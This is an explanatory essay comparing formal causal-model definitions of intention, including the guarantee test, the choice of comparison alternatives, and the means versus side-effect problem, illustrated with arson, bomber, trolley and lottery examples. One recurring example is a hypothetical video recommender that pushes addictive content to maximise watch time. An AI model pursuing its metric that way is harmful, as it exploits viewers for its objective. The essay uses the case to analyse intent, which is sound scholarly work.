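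Ashton calls the requirement that an intended outcome be the best possible one "quite extreme", since a result may only need to be good enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also see a problem, but they attribute it partly to the word "intends". They think it sounds odd to say that someone who buys a ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends a cure that has a 30% chance of happening, and they would say "hopes" in both cases. They add that, for hopes, it may make sense to include every reasonably good result, such as any prize over $10,000.

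Probability matters less in law. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, discusses an assassin who shoots from so far away that the bullet will probably miss. If it hits, the assassin should count as having intended to shoot the victim, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. On this view, an intended outcome must be foreseeable to the agent but need not be likely. All three definitions fit this view, since none of them sets a minimum probability. An assessor who shares the intuition about lottery tickets would have to add one and explain why it doesn't excuse the assassin.

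### Guaranteeing an outcome in particular settings

Ward and colleagues dispense with the search for a best value. Instead of guaranteeing a whole variable, they guarantee its outcome only in chosen settings of the background factors. They call this a *contextual intervention*. If the agent follows policy π, and *w* is a set of settings, the intervention gives a variable *Y* the following value in setting *e*:

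- if *e* is in *w*, the value that *Y* would have under π;
- if *e* is not in *w*, the value that its ordinary equation gives.

By their definition, an agent who follows π *intentionally causes* the outcome of *O* in setting *e* if there is a set of variables ***Y*** that includes *O*, and a set of settings for each of those variables, such that:

1. *e* is one of the settings chosen for *O*;
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with each variable in ***Y*** as under π in its chosen settings), for some alternative policy π′ in the reference set; and
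3. no smaller set of variables or settings satisfies the second condition.

When the bomb is certain to explode, the plane case has only one setting. As in the table, shopping is worth 101 if the payout is guaranteed, −9 if the deaths are guaranteed, and 91 if the explosion is guaranteed. The owner therefore intentionally causes the payout and the explosion but not the deaths.

The unreliable bomb has two settings, "works" and "dud", and bombing is worth 1.35. If we guarantee the payout only in the setting where the bomb works, shopping is worth 1 + 0.015 × 100 = 2.5, so the payout passes. Guaranteeing the explosion in that setting makes shopping worth 1 + 0.015 × 90 = 2.35, so the explosion passes too. Guaranteeing the deaths makes shopping worth only 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, which is less than 1.35, so the deaths fail. The dud setting is never part of a minimal set, because nothing happens to the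 plane then, whatever the owner does.

In the surgery case, this test also identifies the cure as intended, without having to rank the two results. Where the operation would succeed, guaranteeing the cure makes not operating worth 30, so the doctor intends the cure. Where it would fail, the patient dies with or without surgery, so guaranteeing the death leaves not operating at 0, far below 29, and the doctor does not intend the death.

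In the lottery, if the $20,000 prize is guaranteed in the settings where the ticket would win it, not buying is worth 1.00. If the $5,000,000 prize is guaranteed in the settings where the ticket would win that prize, not buying is worth 0.50. Both values exceed 0.30, so the buyer intended to win whichever prize the ticket wins. This verdict seems closer to why people buy lottery tickets than the other two.

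Ward and colleagues keep the first step of the 2018 definition almost intact. They prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable, then there is at least one setting in which the agent intentionally causes that variable's outcome. The 2018 guarantee covers every setting, so the proof starts with all of them and removes settings until no more can be removed. At least one must remain, because otherwise the variable would not have been needed. The 2024 definition replaces the step from the variable to the value.

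### A viewer who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues argue that this replacement is necessary, with the example of a video recommender. The system can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Half of viewers prefer comedy and half prefer drama. A viewer will watch anything addictive, but will watch comedy or drama only if it matches their preference. The system gets utility from watch time, so it does as well by matching each viewer's taste as by showing everyone addictive content. Suppose it does the latter.

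Now suppose viewers sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system a lot of watch time. The system has no influence over whether they fall asleep. Ordinarily, we would say that it intended to keep people watching while they were awake but did not intend the hours of video that played while they slept. Ward and colleagues say that the 2018 definition gets both verdicts wrong.

They give no figures for the sleepers, so let 10% of viewers fall asleep, 45% be awake and prefer comedy, and 45% be awake and prefer drama. Watching while awake is worth 1 to the system, and a night of playing to a sleeper is worth 3. Compare addictive content with showing everyone comedy:

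- Addictive content is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.
- Showing everyone comedy is worth 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75.

We can treat the result as one variable with three values: "not watched", "watched awake" and "played to a sleeper". If this variable were guaranteed to take the value it would have under addictive content, showing comedy would be worth 1.2, so the system intended to affect the variable. Addictive content can lead to "watched awake" or "played to a sleeper", and the second is worth more. The 2018 definition therefore implies that the system intended to play videos to sleepers and did not intend for anyone to watch while awake.

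Under the 2024 definition, guaranteeing that drama lovers watch would alone raise the value of showing comedy from 0.75 to 1.2, so the system intentionally causes them to watch. The same calculation applies to comedy lovers if we compare addictive content with showing everyone drama. The system does not intend the sleepers' watch time, because it is the same under every policy and guaranteeing it adds nothing.

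How much this counts against the 2018 definition depends on the model's variables. If the model records only whether a video played, the definition implies that the system intended videos to play even for sleepers, which is one mistake instead of two. If the model has one variable for watching while awake and another for sleeping, the definition gets both verdicts right. Guaranteeing the sleep would not change the system's choice, so the system intended to affect only the watching, and the best value of that variable is "watched". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that verdicts about intention depend on the choice of variables, so they could attribute the mistakes to the first two models. But an assessor may not know in advance which variables need splitting, and the 2024 definition gives the right verdicts in all three models.

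### Why an intended outcome must have the decision as a cause

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The case of the sleeping viewer illustrates this.

Most of the proof shows that a different decision would have prevented the outcome. Suppose the plane's owner intentionally causes the payout in some setting, with shopping as the alternative. If the insurer would also have paid in that setting had the owner gone shopping, guaranteeing the payout there would make no difference. We could then drop that setting from the guarantee and shopping would look just as good as before. But the definition allows only settings that we cannot drop, so the insurer would not have paid if the owner had gone shopping. The other two conditions for actual causation are easy to meet, because the owner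 did bomb the plane and the insurer did pay in that setting, and a single decision has no smaller part that could be the cause. The decision to bomb the plane therefore caused the payout.

The theorem concerns the agent's model, so the agent's action doesn't have to succeed in reality. In another of Ashton's variants, a law-enforcement agency has sold the owner a fake bomb that the owner believes might explode. Like Bob with his lapsed insurance, the owner still intended to be paid. The theorem implies only that the owner believed there were settings in which planting the bomb would cause a payout.

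Ward and colleagues also draw the corollary that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* adopts both results in its account of intent. The corollary holds when the test guarantees one outcome at a time, but it can fail when an agent has two reasons that interact.

Suppose that Ann is ordering furniture, and that the shop will paint her walls to match whatever she orders. White walls are worth 5 to her, a match between walls and furniture is worth 10, and white furniture costs 1 more than brown. White furniture is worth 5 + 10 − 1 = 14 and brown is worth 10, so she orders white. Consider what brown furniture would be worth under each guarantee:

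- With white walls guaranteed, it would be worth 5, because the walls would no longer match.
- With a match guaranteed, it would be worth 10, as before.
- With both guaranteed, it would be worth 15.

Only the two guarantees together reach 14. The definition therefore implies that Ann intentionally caused the match by choosing white, although brown furniture would have matched as well. This verdict contradicts the corollary and also seems wrong.

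The proof assumed that guaranteeing something that would have happened anyway makes no difference. Here it does, because guaranteeing white walls changes whether the walls and furniture match. The theorem is still true, because actual causation allows us to hold other facts fixed. If we hold the white walls fixed and change the furniture to brown, the match disappears, so Ann's decision is still an actual cause of the match, though not a but-for cause. In general, we can repair the proof by holding fixed the other outcomes that the test guarantees in that setting.

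### How hard the definitions are to compute

All three definitions require a search through sets of outcomes, and each extra variable doubles the number of sets. Checking one set is quick under the 2018 definition, because a program only has to solve the model's equations in each setting and average the utilities. But to show that an agent intended to affect a variable, the program has to find a set that passes while every smaller subset of it fails. Leaving out one outcome at a time isn't enough to establish this, because guaranteeing an unwelcome outcome makes the alternative worse, so a set that fails may contain a smaller one that passes.

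Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended to bring about an outcome is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Roughly, this class contains questions of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some condition holds?", where the condition can be checked quickly for any given X and Y. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest of these questions are harder than NP-complete problems. Deciding whether an action is part of an actual cause is known to be this hard. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves that answers to many Σ₂ᵖ questions can be required to compute exactly an earlier measure of blame, which averages an agent's causal responsibility over the situations it thinks possible.

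In practice, applying the 2018 definition may take much less computation, because people usually act for the sake of only a few outcomes. If no relevant set has more than *k* members, the work grows only as a polynomial of degree *k* in the number of variables. For example, 30 variables form more than a billion possible sets, but a program could easily check the 4,525 that have between one and three members.

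The 2024 definition adds a search over settings. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 settings, which have more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets. The theorem's proof shows that when the test concerns a single outcome, we can ignore every setting in which the two policies produce the same result, but this can still leave far too many subsets to check. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every minimal set is infeasible for a trained system, so they guarantee one outcome and see whether the system changes its behavior. If it doesn't, they conclude only that this outcome was not a sufficient reason on its own.

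## Choosing the alternatives for comparison

Bob could only burn his garage or leave it alone, so it was obvious what to compare the fire with. Most choices involve more options, so an assessor has to decide which to include in the reference set, the list of alternatives that the guarantee test compares with the chosen action. Different reference sets can lead to different verdicts about the same person.

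### Three choices with more than one alternative

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and health clinics equally, at 1 each. Program 1 would fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, program 2 would fund 2 schools and 5 clinics, and running either would cost 1 in overhead. Program 1 is therefore worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, program 2 is worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6, and doing nothing is worth 0, so Daniel chooses program 1.

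A guarantee passes the test if it makes some alternative worth at least 8.

| Guaranteed outcome | Program 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If we compare program 1 only with doing nothing, neither the schools nor the clinics are enough alone, but the two together are, so the definition implies that Daniel intended to fund both. If we add program 2 to the reference set, the schools are enough alone, because program 2 would then bring 5 schools and 5 clinics. The clinics alone are still not enough, and the pair no longer counts because a smaller part of it is enough. The definition now implies that Daniel intended to fund the schools but not the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this result problematic and avoid it by comparing program 1 only with doing nothing.

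That comparison leaves something out in their second example, where a man can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life saved at 10, and he loses 10.5 if he ruins the shoes and 1 in time and trouble with either rescue. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5 and saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he saves George.

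Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save George. Doing nothing would be worth 10 if George were sure to survive, but guaranteeing the shoes would add nothing, since they are already safe. Compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to spare his shoes, because that option would be worth 19 if the shoes were sure to survive.

The third example is a choice between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to the man choosing. The first would also impress his girlfriend (worth 3), and the second would please his parents (worth 2). Working itself is worth −1, so the first job is worth 7, the second is worth 6, and having no job is worth 0. He takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because having no job would be worth at least 7 only if he were guaranteed both (5 + 3 = 8). Compared with the second job,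 he intended only to impress his girlfriend. Guaranteeing her admiration would raise the second job's value to 9, but guaranteeing the salary would change nothing because the second job already pays it.

Adding an alternative revealed an intention in the case of the shoes but removed one in the case of the clinics. The salary also stops counting as intended if the reference set includes both jobless life and the second job. Adding alternatives can exclude outcomes that pass the test only in combination, as the clinics did with the schools and the salary did with the girlfriend. An outcome that passes alone will still pass, as long as the chosen action remains strictly the best, because the test requires only one alternative to become good enough.

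One remedy is to test each alternative separately. If we compare program 1 with doing nothing, Daniel intended to fund both schools and clinics, but if we compare it with program 2, he intended to fund only schools. The 2018 definition does not allow this, because it always uses whichever alternative is best under a given guarantee. The 2024 definition is less clear, because it does not specify whether the alternative must stay the same when we check the smaller guarantees. When Ward and colleagues restate the 2018 definition in their own notation, they use a single alternative throughout, which suggests they had separate tests in mind.

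### When two options are equally good

Ties are a more serious problem. If the reference set contains an option worth exactly as much as the chosen one, that option is already at least as good without guaranteeing any outcomes, so the empty set of outcomes passes. Because the empty set is a proper subset of every other set, no other set is minimal and no outcome counts as intended.

This follows from the text of both the 2018 and 2024 definitions. Neither excludes the empty set, and one of Ward and colleagues' proofs depends on counting it.

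Their video recommender, without the sleeping viewers, is such a case. It knows each viewer's taste and can show one of three kinds of content for each of two tastes, which gives it nine policies. Four of these, including matching tastes and showing everyone addictive content, keep everyone watching and are worth 1. Ward and colleagues conclude that a system that shows everyone addictive content intended people to watch, because any alternative would be just as good if people were certain to watch anyway. But matching tastes was already just as good, so if the reference set includes it and we do not test each alternative separately, the system intended nothing under their definition.

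Their verdict does hold if the only alternative is to show everyone comedy, as in the earlier calculation with sleeping viewers.

Ties are also much more common than these examples suggest, because people can usually do the same thing in several ways. Suppose Bob could have started his fire with either petrol or paraffin, at the same cost and with the same result, so each fire is worth 30. If the reference set includes every option he had, the definition implies that he intended nothing by the petrol fire, not even to get the insurance money.

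If we ignore the empty set and compare petrol with paraffin, guaranteeing the destruction of Alice's car leaves the two fires tied. The destruction then passes the test because no smaller set is left to rule it out, so Bob would wrongly count as having intended to destroy the car. Requiring the guarantee to make an alternative strictly better than the chosen action gives the right result for Bob, but it fails whenever an action has no drawbacks. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice watering her plants so that they grow. If watering takes no effort and the plants were sure to grow anyway, not watering would be exactly as good as watering but no better, so the stricter test would wrongly imply that she did not water them to make them grow.

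A more promising repair is to merge the tied options. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, discusses Debbie, who can press one of three buttons. Buttons A and B would each give her what she wants, and C would not. Her desire gives her no reason to press A rather than B, but it gives her a reason to press A or B rather than C. Similarly, if we merge the petrol and paraffin fires into one option, "burn", we get back the original model, in which Bob intended to be paid.

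Merging options hides any difference between them, though. If we merge addictive content with matching tastes, we can conclude that the recommender intended people to watch, but we can no longer ask why it used addictive content to achieve this. If the two options tie exactly, watch time cannot explain the choice. *Beyond Rationalism* suggests that when an agent's reasons don't single out one option, something else, such as a further psychological tendency, has to explain the choice. But suppose the system misjudged the tastes of 1% of viewers. Matching tastes would then be worth 0.99, and guaranteeing that those viewers watch would raise that value to 1. The system would have chosen addictive content over matching tastes in order to keep that 1%.

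### Reasons for one thing rather than another

Some philosophers think that all reasons involve a comparison of this kind, a view called *contrastivism*. In an example Snedegar uses, a friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a lemon cake. On Snedegar's account, an objective gives you a reason *for* an option in a set if that option serves the objective better than every other option in the set, and a reason *against* it if some other option in the set serves the objective better.

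On this account, the clinics are a reason for Daniel to choose program 1 rather than do nothing, because program 1 funds more of them. Program 2 funds even more, so the clinics become a reason against program 1 when program 2 is also an option. On this view, the result that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call problematic is a good answer to "Why program 1, out of all three options?" but a bad answer to "Why did Daniel fund anything?" Snedegar is writing about considerations that count in favour of an action, which need not be the agent's motives, but the two questions are just as different for motives.

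Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, argues that intention itself is a relation between an agent, an action and an alternative. In Peet's version of the poison case, a billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers that a family is inside and reluctantly keeps pumping. Peet holds that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live.

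The guarantee test doesn't support the first of these claims. Suppose the payment is worth 3 to Ben and the deaths are worth −2, so pumping is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Ben would stop if the payment were guaranteed, because stopping would then be worth 3, but he would still pump if the deaths were guaranteed, because stopping would then be worth −2. So even compared with stopping, Ben intended only to get the money. The two approaches differ because Peet is describing the whole course of action Ben has committed himself to, while the guarantee test identifies the parts of it that attracted him. An assessor can therefore accept that intentions depend on the alternatives without accepting that Ben intended the deaths.

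### Rules for choosing the reference set

The simplest rule is to compare an action with a default, usually doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who also use a default action to define praise, point out that people often make this comparison themselves and that it saves computation. But the rule cannot be applied when the agent chose the default, because it leaves no alternative to compare. Suppose a man could easily pull his drowning uncle out of a lake, but does nothing because he will inherit 100. A comparison with rescuing his uncle would show that he did nothing in order to inherit, because the rescue would be worth 0, but 100 if he were sure to inherit anyway. The rule does not allow that comparison. Snedegar reports a similar objection to defining reasons by comparison with doing nothing, namely that people sometimes have a reason to do nothing.

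Another rule adds to the comparison the action that other people would expect or consider right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this rule to identify the intention to spare the shoes. It also fits how people ask for explanations, since we tend to ask why someone did one thing when we expected another. The drawback is that a person's intention then depends partly on social norms. Two rescuers with the same beliefs and utilities could have different intentions because their societies expect different things of them.

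Besides the trouble with Daniel and with ties, the 2015 definition still leaves the assessor some discretion. Although it compares an action with everything the agent could have done, the assessor has to decide how finely to divide the options. Snedegar discusses a well-known example in which a professor who always procrastinates is invited to review an important book. If she declines, a less qualified but reliable colleague will write the review. Suppose a review by the colleague is worth 5, a review by her is worth 10, and there is a 10% chance she would write it if she accepted. Accepting is then worth 1, so she declines. Guaranteeing a review as good as the colleague's would make accepting worth at least 5, so by this definition she declined in order to get the book reviewed. But if we list "accept and write the review" as a separate option, it is worth more than declining even without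 the guarantee (10 rather than 5), so by the same definition there was no intention behind her refusal.

A fourth rule would include only the options that the agent was deciding between. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, argue that people form intentions in answer to a practical question, modelled as a set of mutually exclusive actions under deliberation. Someone deciding what to have for dinner might be choosing between hamburgers, halibut and risotto. Their theory is about which intentions a rational person must have together, but the same set could serve as a reference set. The agent's own deliberation would then determine the alternatives. If the rescuer never noticed Tom and Jim, saving them would not be in the set, so we couldn't say that he left them to drown to save his shoes.

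However, the rule needs a record of deliberation, which may not exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* describes Andrew Jordan's objection that a virtuous person takes a sick pet to the vet without considering any alternative. We would still want to say that she went for the pet's sake.

### Is the choice ad hoc?

Since no rule works everywhere, a critic can object that assessors will pick whichever reference set gives the verdict they want. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate this objection and reply that there are principled reasons for using a smaller set, whose members will often be the actions appropriate from various viewpoints. For example, the default is typically the least burdensome action for the agent, while the socially optimal action is appropriate from society's viewpoint. They concede that it may not be obvious which action is appropriate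 from a given viewpoint, and that people may disagree about the right model.

This reply shows that an assessor can defend a particular reference set, but not that it is the only defensible one. In the shoes example, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the verdict they want and then find a set that produces it. That is a reasonable way to develop a definition, but in a dispute, the rescuer's critics would insist on including Tom and Jim, and his friends would insist on leaving them out.

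Contrastivists face the same charge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one common answer, that the question under discussion determines the alternatives. It also describes Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's more sceptical view that no set of alternatives is the relevant one and that we should suspend judgment about claims that don't specify a comparison.

Some comparisons are misleading even when they are explicit. The encyclopedia's example is that you ought to burn down your neighbour's house while she is at work rather than while she is inside. Suppose we compare Bob's fire with a second fire in which Alice is in the garage, and that her death would cost him 50. The second fire would be worth 30 − 50 = −20. Guaranteeing the insurance money would not change that value, because he would get the money either way, but guaranteeing Alice's survival would raise it to 30. Compared with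 the second fire, Bob's only intention was to keep Alice alive.

The arithmetic is correct, but it explains why Bob burned an empty garage, not why he burned a garage at all. An assessor can guard against substituting one question for another by choosing the question before running the test and stating the alternative in the verdict, as in "the man saved George, rather than Tom and Jim, partly to spare his shoes."

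## Telling means from foreseen side effects

Bob had no use for the destruction of Alice's car, so it was easy to classify as a side effect. The classification is harder when a harm is very close to something the agent did need. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, largely because of the *doctrine of double effect*. This moral principle holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

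The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own lives. One traditional version permits an action with a bad effect only if the action is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect. Applying the condition about the agent's intention requires a way to tell what the agent intended from what the agent merely foresaw. That distinction can be sound even if the doctrine is false. *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (Markoč, 2016) argues that intentions in themselves never make an action right or wrong, but accepts that someone who goes for a run foresees getting tired without intending it.

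### Two bombers

The standard example has two pilots. In Bratman's version, which Di Nucci quotes in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to do it by bombing a school, which will kill the children and terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, and he has worried about it a great deal.

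Suppose each pilot assigns a value of 100 to weakening the enemy, −30 to the children's deaths, and −1 to flying the raid. Each raid is then worth 69, and staying at base is worth 0. The guarantee test is to work out what staying at base would be worth if an outcome of the raid were certain to happen anyway.

| Guaranteed outcome | Terror Bomber stays at base | Strategic Bomber stays at base |
|---|---|---|
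| None | 0 | 0 |
| The children die | 70 | −30 |
| Morale collapses | 100 | no such outcome |
| The plant is destroyed | no such outcome | 100 |

In Terror Bomber's model, an arrow runs from the deaths to the collapse of morale, so if the deaths were guaranteed, he would get what he wants without flying. He therefore intended them, although he regrets them as much as Strategic Bomber does. In Strategic Bomber's model, nothing he wants depends on the deaths, so they are a side effect.

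Di Nucci objects that the example leaves open what the pilots believe and which options they have. Suppose that a single raid would destroy both the plant and the school, and that both pilots believe either loss would be enough to weaken the enemy. Di Nucci asks how the same motives and beliefs could then produce different intentions. Under the guarantee test, both pilots intended both outcomes, because staying at base would be worth 70 if the deaths were guaranteed and 100 if the destruction of the plant were guaranteed. Their intentions differ only if Strategic Bomber sees no military use in the deaths.

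### Bennett's test question

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a critic of the doctrine, tried to separate the two pilots with a counterfactual question: would each of them have been more reluctant to fly if he had expected nobody to die? He noticed that the answer depends on what else we change along with that belief:

1. If we change nothing else, Terror Bomber still expects morale to collapse and Strategic Bomber still expects to destroy the plant, so both go ahead.
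2. If we change everything the pilots would infer from the absence of deaths, both cancel. Terror Bomber infers that morale will hold, and Strategic Bomber infers that his bombs will miss the plant.
3. If we change only what the deaths would have caused, Terror Bomber cancels and Strategic Bomber goes ahead.

The third reading gives the right answer. It is effectively the same as the removal test, because an intervention on the deaths changes only their effects. With the figures above, Terror Bomber's raid would be worth −1 without the deaths, while Strategic Bomber's would be worth 99. The second reading treats the absence of deaths as an observation, from which a pilot can infer that the bombs missed their target.

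Bennett accepted that the third reading separates the pilots, but he doubted that the difference mattered morally. He pointed out that Strategic Bomber will also be glad to hear that many civilians have died, because it means the bombs went off in the right place. Delaney (2006) replies in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* that this is only an *evidentiary desire*, a wish for signs of success that usually arises after the act and does not motivate it.

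A common objection to counterfactual tests is that Terror Bomber would be delighted if the enemy miraculously lost heart without anyone dying. He would not fly back to kill the survivors, so it may seem that he never intended the deaths. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, answers that the bomber's delight shows only that he did not want the deaths as an end. In the causal model, the objection fails as an argument against the test because it uses Bennett's first reading, which removes the deaths but keeps the collapse of morale that they were supposed to cause.

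Another of Markoč's examples, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, does count against the removal test. You give a party for fun, knowing that it will leave a mess and that your friends will feel indebted and help clean up. You would not give the party without their help, but you don't give it in order to be helped. Suppose that the fun is worth 10 and that cleaning up alone would be worth −15. Removing the help lowers the value of the party from 10 to −5, so the removal test wrongly counts the help as intended. The guarantee test avoids this mistake, because if you gave no party but your friends were certain to help, there would be nothing to clean and the evening would still be worth 0.

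### What the terror bomber needs

Bennett's more damaging argument is that Terror Bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be out of action only for long enough that everyone believes they are dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. Strictly speaking, then, he intended a temporary condition and merely foresaw that it would be permanent. Bennett found this result absurd and concluded that the idea of intending something as a means may have no firm theoretical basis. His argument also applies to Bob, who needs his garage to lie in ashes only until the insurer pays.

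Separating "for a while" from "for ever" is sometimes right, so we shouldn't rule it out altogether. In another of Bennett's examples, a politician breaks up a trade union solely to prevent a strike in December, knowing that the union will never recover. He seems to have intended the temporary collapse and only foreseen the permanent one.

In a causal model, Bennett's argument splits the children's deaths into two variables: whether they seem dead until the war ends, and whether they are dead for good. If the bombs cause both, but only seeming dead affects morale, then staying at base is worth 100 when the children are guaranteed to seem dead and −30 when they are guaranteed to be dead for good. The deaths Terror Bomber causes then look like a side effect, just as Strategic Bomber's do.

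Fitzpatrick and Delaney both reply that this leaves out the fact that the bomber makes people seem dead by killing them. In the model, their reply adds an arrow from being dead to seeming dead. Guaranteeing the deaths then brings about the appearance, the collapse of morale and a value of 70, so he intended the deaths after all. But Fitzpatrick concedes that the bomber can answer that he only meant the bombs to put people in a condition that looks like death, and that their actually being dead contributed nothing more to his aim.

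Delaney also discusses a case from the philosopher Mark Johnston in which the extra arrow is not available. Enemy leaders are hiding in an impregnable fortress, where they can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. They will surrender if they see explosions. The screens would show the same thing whether or not anyone died, so the deaths do not cause the surrender. This is clearly a terror bombing, but in the model the deaths are not on the causal path from the bombing to the surrender.

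This difficulty is known as the *closeness problem*, after a remark by the philosopher Philippa Foot. She imagined cave explorers with a stick of dynamite, trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit while flood water rises. Foot thought it ridiculous for them to claim that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and not to kill him, but she admitted that it is hard to say what makes the two too close to separate.

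### One variable or two on the looped track

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same problem in two trolley cases. In both, a trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track with one man on it. In the ordinary case, the side track leads away from the five. In the *loop* case, it rejoins the main track before reaching them, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the man and stops.

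Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of utility for each death and 0.1 for pulling the lever. Pulling is worth −1.1 in both cases, and not pulling is worth −5. On the ordinary side track, if the man's death were guaranteed, not pulling would be worth −6. The agent would still pull, so his death is a side effect. In the loop case, whether his death is a means or a side effect depends on how many variables describe what happens to him. The table shows the value of not pulling under each guarantee.

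| Guaranteed outcome | Separate variables for "hit" and "dies" | One variable, "dies", which stops the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 | not in the model |
| The man dies | −6 | −1 |

If the model uses separate variables for the hit and the man's death, the hit causes both the death and the trolley's stop. The agent then intended the trolley to hit the man but did not intend him to die. If one variable represents both the hit and the death, the agent intended his death, even though the track, the lever and the agent's utilities are the same.

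Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, saying that intention is "very much model dependent", as causation and blameworthiness are. Halpern's treatment of Suzy and Billy already relied on adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the merged model is appropriate when the agent cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This fits the idea that the model represents the agent's beliefs, since a model that separates two things the agent has never separated in thought would misrepresent those beliefs.

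Adding a variable can also reveal an intention. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies for an exam in order to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each and studying costs 1, so studying is worth 19. If the job alone is guaranteed, not studying is worth only 10. If the grades are guaranteed, not studying is worth 20, because the job follows from them. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying the better choice, and the definition implies that she did not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and move the value of the grades to it. Guaranteeing the accomplishment or the job alone is not enough, but guaranteeing both is, so the definition now implies that she intended both.

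Their suggestion about imagination implies that an assessor should use the distinctions that the agent draws. Gilbert Harman had made a similar proposal in response to Bennett, who thought that it would not help much. An arsonist would draw the distinction between temporary and permanent destruction merely by imagining time running backwards after the insurer pays. Even hearing the test question could be enough. If a philosopher had put it to Bob the day before the fire, this rule would imply that he intended less damage to his garage than if he had never heard the question.

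Bennett later proposed a rule that does not depend on the individual agent. As Delaney reports it, the rule treats two effects as one if an ordinary person would find it inconceivable to bring about one without the other. We can imagine bombs accurate enough to spare the school next to the plant, but we cannot conceive of restoring people who have been blown to pieces. The rule therefore merges seeming dead and being dead in the bomber's case, and presumably separates the union's temporary collapse from its permanent collapse. On the looped track, it seems to favour separate variables, since people can conceive of someone surviving a collision with a trolley. Delaney objects that he does not know how to extend the rule to new cases, such as killing one of two conjoined twins who share vital organs.

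### Merging what belongs together

Fitzpatrick instead proposes that an effect is too close to the agent's means if the means *constitutes* it rather than merely causing it. Diverting the trolley causes the death of the man on the ordinary side track, but the cave man's being blown to bits constitutes his being killed. So the explorers cannot aim at blowing him to bits without aiming at killing him, provided they know how the two are related.

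On this view, a modeller merges two variables when one constitutes the other and draws an arrow between them when one causes the other. A good independent reason for merging is that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's utilities cover every combination of values, so a model that separates "in pieces" from "dead" must assign a utility to the state in which the man is in pieces and alive.

Whether one event constitutes another sometimes depends on timing. Fitzpatrick discusses a woman who cuts an attacker on Monday to distract him and get away, foreseeing that he will die of the wound on Tuesday. The cut and the death are separate events, so she can intend the first without the second. By the same reasoning, the agent in the loop case intended the man's death if the man would die on impact, but perhaps not if he would die in hospital the next day. Fitzpatrick accepts that some cases will be unclear,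 and compares them to dusk, which does not stop us from telling day from night. He also makes an exception for relations that exist only by convention. A teacher who gives a student the F he deserves, knowing that university rules make anyone with an F ineligible for financial aid, need not intend him to lose the aid.

The rule causes a larger problem when bystanders are inside the target. Suppose that a pilot destroys a whole district to kill one militant, and that killing the militant is worth 100, the civilian deaths are worth −30 and the flight costs 1. Flying is then worth 69. If the militant and the civilians have separate variables, guaranteeing the civilian deaths makes staying at base worth −30. The pilot would still fly, so those deaths are a side effect. But Fitzpatrick holds that destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it. If we therefore use one variable for everyone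 in the district, guaranteeing all the deaths makes staying worth 70. The pilot would then stay, so the test counts all the deaths as intended. Yet Fitzpatrick agrees that the civilians' presence was incidental to the plan. On this account, an agent can intend an outcome that was no part of its reason for acting, but the guarantee test was designed to capture a different sense of intention.

Merging also leaves open which *descriptions* of an event the agent intended. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a magnate who will save a million lives through famine relief if you enter his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. You claim that you intended only to kill a mammal. Treating the mammal's death and the keeper's death as one event rules out this excuse. But Markoč points out that someone who intends to kill five people need not intend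 to kill a prime number of people, although they cannot do the first without the second. A rule for merging therefore has to count killing the keeper as intended without also counting killing a prime number of people as intended.

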